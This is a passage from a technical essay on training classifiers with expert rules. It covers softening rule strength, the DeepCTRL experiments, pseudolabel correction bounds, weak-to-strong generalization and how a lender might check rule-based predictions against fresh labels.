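The evidence for softening is weaker than it looks from the averages. If the runs at each probability were independent, the results at 0.8 and 1.0 on Mushroom would differ by only 1.1 standard errors, and those at 0.6 and 1.0 on Wine by 1.7. Alkan and colleagues compare variants on the same rules and splits, so a paired analysis might give a clearer answer, but they don't report one.

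The combined score shows no clear pattern and is hard to reconcile with the gains inside coverage. If this experiment used the same kind of rules as the others, each rule covered at least 5 percent of the records. Those records all went into the test set and made up at least a fifth of it. A gain of 0.249 on Mushroom should then raise a coverage-weighted score by about 0.05, unless performance fell outside coverage, but the reported rise is only 0.009.

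In this experiment, a rule was "mistaken" only in that the test labels didn't change to match it. The researchers had made the rules by altering ones extracted from a model. Mistaken rules may have improved accuracy because they could still be right about many covered cases, and because a model that had seen no covered records had plenty of room to improve. But Mushroom has only two classes, so at $p = 0.4$ most synthetic examples carried the opposite class to the rule's, and accuracy still rose by 0.206. The average gain therefore isn't good evidence that the rules' classes were right.

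Softening a rule can help because other data can then outweigh it more easily. Suppose the model can't distinguish 100 synthetic applicants from 70 real ones whom the lender rejected. With full confidence in the rule, the group has 100 approvals and 70 rejections, so the model approves everyone in it. With $p = 0.8$, the group has 80 approvals and 90 rejections, so the model rejects everyone. That is an improvement if the old rejections were sound. Alkan and colleagues point out that nobody knows the best probability in advance, because it depends on how well the rule matches future cases.

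### Testing a rule by varying its strength

DeepCTRL lets users set a rule's strength after training, so they can look for the right amount of trust to place in the rule. Seo and colleagues used it to forecast weekly sales of retail goods, under the rule that raising a price must not raise predicted sales. The rule holds better for some goods than for others, so they grouped the goods by the correlation between price changes and sales changes.

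For goods with a correlation below −0.2 or below −0.3, DeepCTRL's forecasts were more accurate than those of a network trained without the rule. In the broader group below −0.1, the rule no longer helped, with an average error of 0.042 with the rule and 0.041 without it.

The researchers then applied the network trained on the group below −0.2 to other goods, without retraining it.

| Goods tested | Rule strength with the lowest error |
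|---|---|
| Correlation below −0.2, as in training | 0.45 |
| Correlation below −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Positive correlation (two groups) | 0 |

Adjusting the rule's strength reduced the error when the network was transferred to the broader group. DeepCTRL's error was 0.045, compared with 0.050 for a transferred network without the rule. But forecasts for goods whose sales tended to rise with price were much worse even with the rule switched off, because the network had also learned from data in which sales fell as prices rose.

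Seo and colleagues' second test used 70,000 patient records, half of them from people with cardiovascular disease. The rule was that higher systolic blood pressure must raise the predicted risk. More than 70 percent of patients with a pressure above 129.5 had the disease. Seo and colleagues called patients "usual" if their pressure was above this threshold and they had the disease, or if it was below and they didn't. They then mixed usual and unusual patients in different proportions.

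| Dataset | Usual patients | Rule strength with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Training population | 30% | 0 |
| Target 1 | 77% | 1 |
| Target 2 | 50% | Between 0 and 1 |
| Target 3 | 40% | About 0.5 |

On target 1, the error kept falling until the strength reached 1.4, which is outside the range used in training. Of the three targets, the one that the rule fitted best also had the highest optimal strength.

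The best strength doesn't depend only on how often the rule is right, though. In target 3 the rule fits only a minority of patients, yet a strength of about 0.5 worked best. This is probably because the network had learned from a population with even fewer usual patients, and the rule partly offset what it had learned there. So a lender that finds a best strength of 0.5 can't conclude that its rule is right half the time.

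Seo and colleagues found these strengths by measuring errors on labelled cases from each target population, so anyone using the method to test a rule needs such labels too.

Approximate knowledge can still be useful. *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) corrupted the expert knowledge given to a model by shifting it at random or deleting up to half of it on average. The model still beat one trained on data alone in 35 of 36 conditions. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) constrained how a network's average prediction varies with chosen features, using curves that couldn't match the true relationship exactly. The constraint improved both measures of performance at every training size.

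These errors are mild. The corruptions in the landmark experiment were random, so neighbouring pieces of knowledge could compensate for one another, and the curves in the other study were still a decent approximation. A rule with the wrong age limit, by contrast, is wrong in the same direction for everyone whose age falls between the stated limit and the correct one.

### How a model can be more accurate than its rule

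A model trained on a rule's labels doesn't always copy the rule's mistakes. In the film-review experiment, the rule based on the word "incredible" mislabels a review that calls watching the film an incredible burden. A model that represents the meaning of the text places this review near other negative ones, most of which the "horrible" rule has labelled correctly. If the model gives similar reviews the same class, it will classify this one as negative, contradicting the "incredible" rule.

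Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction, and their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions for it. The theorem applies to the covered inputs of one true class, where the rules mislabel a share $\alpha$ below one half. It assumes that any large enough set of inputs that the rules label correctly, and on which the classifier is robust and correct, has many neighbours among the mislabelled inputs. Because the classifier is robust on that set, it also gives those neighbours the correct class, so some of its disagreements with the rules are corrections.

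Without any of these assumptions, a classifier's error is at most its rate of disagreement with the rule labels plus $\alpha$, because it can be wrong only where it disagrees with the rule label or where the rule label is wrong. If disagreement and non-robustness are low enough, Theorem 4.1 replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c)$, where $c$ is the strength of the expansion, and adds a term for inputs where the classifier isn't robust. For negative reviews, $\alpha$ was 11 percent, disagreement was 12 percent and $c$ was about 0.85. Without the term for non-robust inputs, the bound is about 9 percent, below the rules' own error.

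| Covered reviews | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the rules | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound from a tighter version of the theorem | 5% | 37% |
| Error of the model, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The model corrected most of the rules' mistakes on negative reviews but, in its worst run, added to them on positive ones. The bounds point the same way. Averages over the five runs are kinder to the model on positive reviews, with an error of 31 percent and a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so there was little change in either direction. (On negative reviews the published average, 4.5 percent, is slightly above the published worst case, so the two figures can't come from quite the same calculation. Both are far below 11 percent.)

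On negative reviews, the more accurate model disagreed with up to 12 percent of the rule labels, while the bag-of-words model reproduced every label and so kept their full 11 percent error. Choosing between the two models by agreement would therefore select the less accurate one.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the lender a similar correction. The loan rule mislabels every covered applicant who should be rejected, so $\alpha$ for that class is 100 percent instead of less than half. Any correction must come from labels that contradict the rule, such as historical rejections or the labels of another rule.

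Two equally accurate rules can also produce models that differ in accuracy. Li and Cai show that a linear student trained with squared error inherits only the teacher errors it can represent. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In the loan setting, a rule that is wrong about self-employed applicants is more dangerous if employment status is one of the model's features, because the model can then learn the mistake exactly. It is harder for the model to copy errors scattered among applicants with similar features.

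More training data won't necessarily help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own statistical framework, that training on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth as the data grow. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a small neural network that learns from a linear one, and found that with plentiful data the student corrects labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Having some true labels makes it easier to choose when to stop, and Lang and colleagues note that many studies use them for this. In their own work, Lang and colleagues used only the rule labels to decide when to stop, so their results don't depend on having true labels for that choice.

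### Checking covered predictions against fresh labels

For a factual rule, the lender needs a third measure besides agreement and outside-coverage performance. If $y^*$ is a freshly obtained true label, accuracy inside coverage is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|\text{cov}(\mathcal{F},T)|} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{cov}(\mathcal{F},T)} \mathbf{1}[M(x) = y^*].$$

The labels have to be independent of the rule. If they come from the expert who wrote it, they will probably repeat the rule's mistake. A reviewer who sees the rule label or the model's prediction may also be biased towards it. Historical labels are suitable if the facts haven't changed and the records include enough cases the rule covers, but an expert often writes a rule because one of those conditions isn't met.

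A hundred labels give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model is right on 80 of them, the Wilson interval is 71 to 87 percent. The lender can save effort by labelling only the cases where the unedited model and the rule disagree, which in the earlier example were 60 of 100 covered applicants. With two classes, exactly one of them is right in each of these cases. If the rule is right on 45 of the 60, following it on all of them gives 30 more correct predictions than following the model. This comparison shows whether the rule or the model is more accurate, but it doesn't count the applicants that both get wrong.

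Repayment labels will eventually reveal a rule that wrongly approves a group, but not one that wrongly rejects a group, because the lender doesn't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. To find out, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants the rule rejects and accept some losses.

Fresh labels can also help decide where to use a rule. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak language model's internal activations whether the model's answer is correct. They trained the network on questions with known answers, then used it on other sets of multiple-choice questions to select which of the weak model's answers a stronger model should learn from.

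The smallest teacher in one family of models was right 52.6 percent of the time. Its largest student was right 86.0 percent of the time when trained on a random selection of the teacher's answers, 87.1 percent with the trusted ones and 87.0 percent with true answers. Training on trusted answers was significantly worse than training on true ones in only two of eight teacher-student pairs. The trust scores became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

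A rule has no internal activations, but the lender could use fresh labels instead of historical ones to train a gate like the one described earlier, and teach the classifier the rule only on cases where the gate predicts the rule is right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test this.

### When there are no fresh labels

Without true labels, the lender can sometimes still calculate a range for the model's accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and the rule assigns one of them to every covered applicant. If the model agrees with the rule on a share $a$ of them and the rule is right on a share $r$, then

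$$|a + r - 1| \;\le\; \text{Acc}_{\text{in}} \;\le\; 1 - |a - r|.$$

If a model agrees with a rule on 90 percent of cases and the rule is 80 percent accurate, the model's accuracy is between 70 and 90 percent. If it always agrees with the rule, its accuracy is also 80 percent.

These are simple cases of Fréchet bounds, the limits on a joint probability when only the individual probabilities are known. Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, 2023) calculate these bounds for classifiers trained on many rules and extend them to precision, recall and F1. They take the accuracy of the rules from a label model, which estimates it from how often the rules agree with one another.

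The method only moves the problem to the label model. If several rules share a mistaken assumption, their agreement can make them look more accurate than they are. A lender with only one rule has nothing to compare it with. If the lender's best guess is that the rule is between 70 and 90 percent accurate, a model that agrees with the rule 95 percent of the time could be anywhere from 65 to 95 percent accurate, a range too wide to support most decisions.

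Maia Polo and colleagues also cite research showing that weakly supervised classifiers often perform well because of a few clean labels, and that training directly on those labels can work about as well. A lender that can get even a small labelled sample should probably do so before relying on bounds. Until then, it can keep running the unedited model in the background and record each disagreement with the rule, so that it knows which cases to check when outcomes arrive. It should also report accuracy inside coverage as unknown rather than substitute a high agreement figure.

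### Why policy rules are different

A lender whose rule sets policy can argue that it needs none of these checks, because the rule's label is correct by definition and agreement is therefore the same as accuracy inside coverage. A model that overrides such a rule violates the policy. If historical labels pull the model back towards rejecting a 28-year-old with a Master's degree, the mechanism may be the same as in the film reviews, but the result is a failure.

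*EndoGov* (2026), a system for assessing risk in endometrial cancer, treats some clinical guidelines as binding. When a case meets the conditions of a hard rule, the system applies the rule outside the neural network, and the rule determines the result. The paper argues that training on such rules would work badly because they concern rare patients, such as those with POLE-ultramutated tumours.

The reply is sound for the model if the clause states the policy correctly, but it doesn't show that the policy is good. A clinic may have to follow a guideline based on mistaken beliefs about which patients are at risk. The lender may have lowered its age limit because someone believed that younger graduates repay their loans. Repayment data can't show that the model was wrong to approve the 28-year-old, but they can give the lender a reason to change the rule. If the lender would withdraw the policy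 over a high default rate, it should track repayment among covered applicants while still judging the model by agreement.
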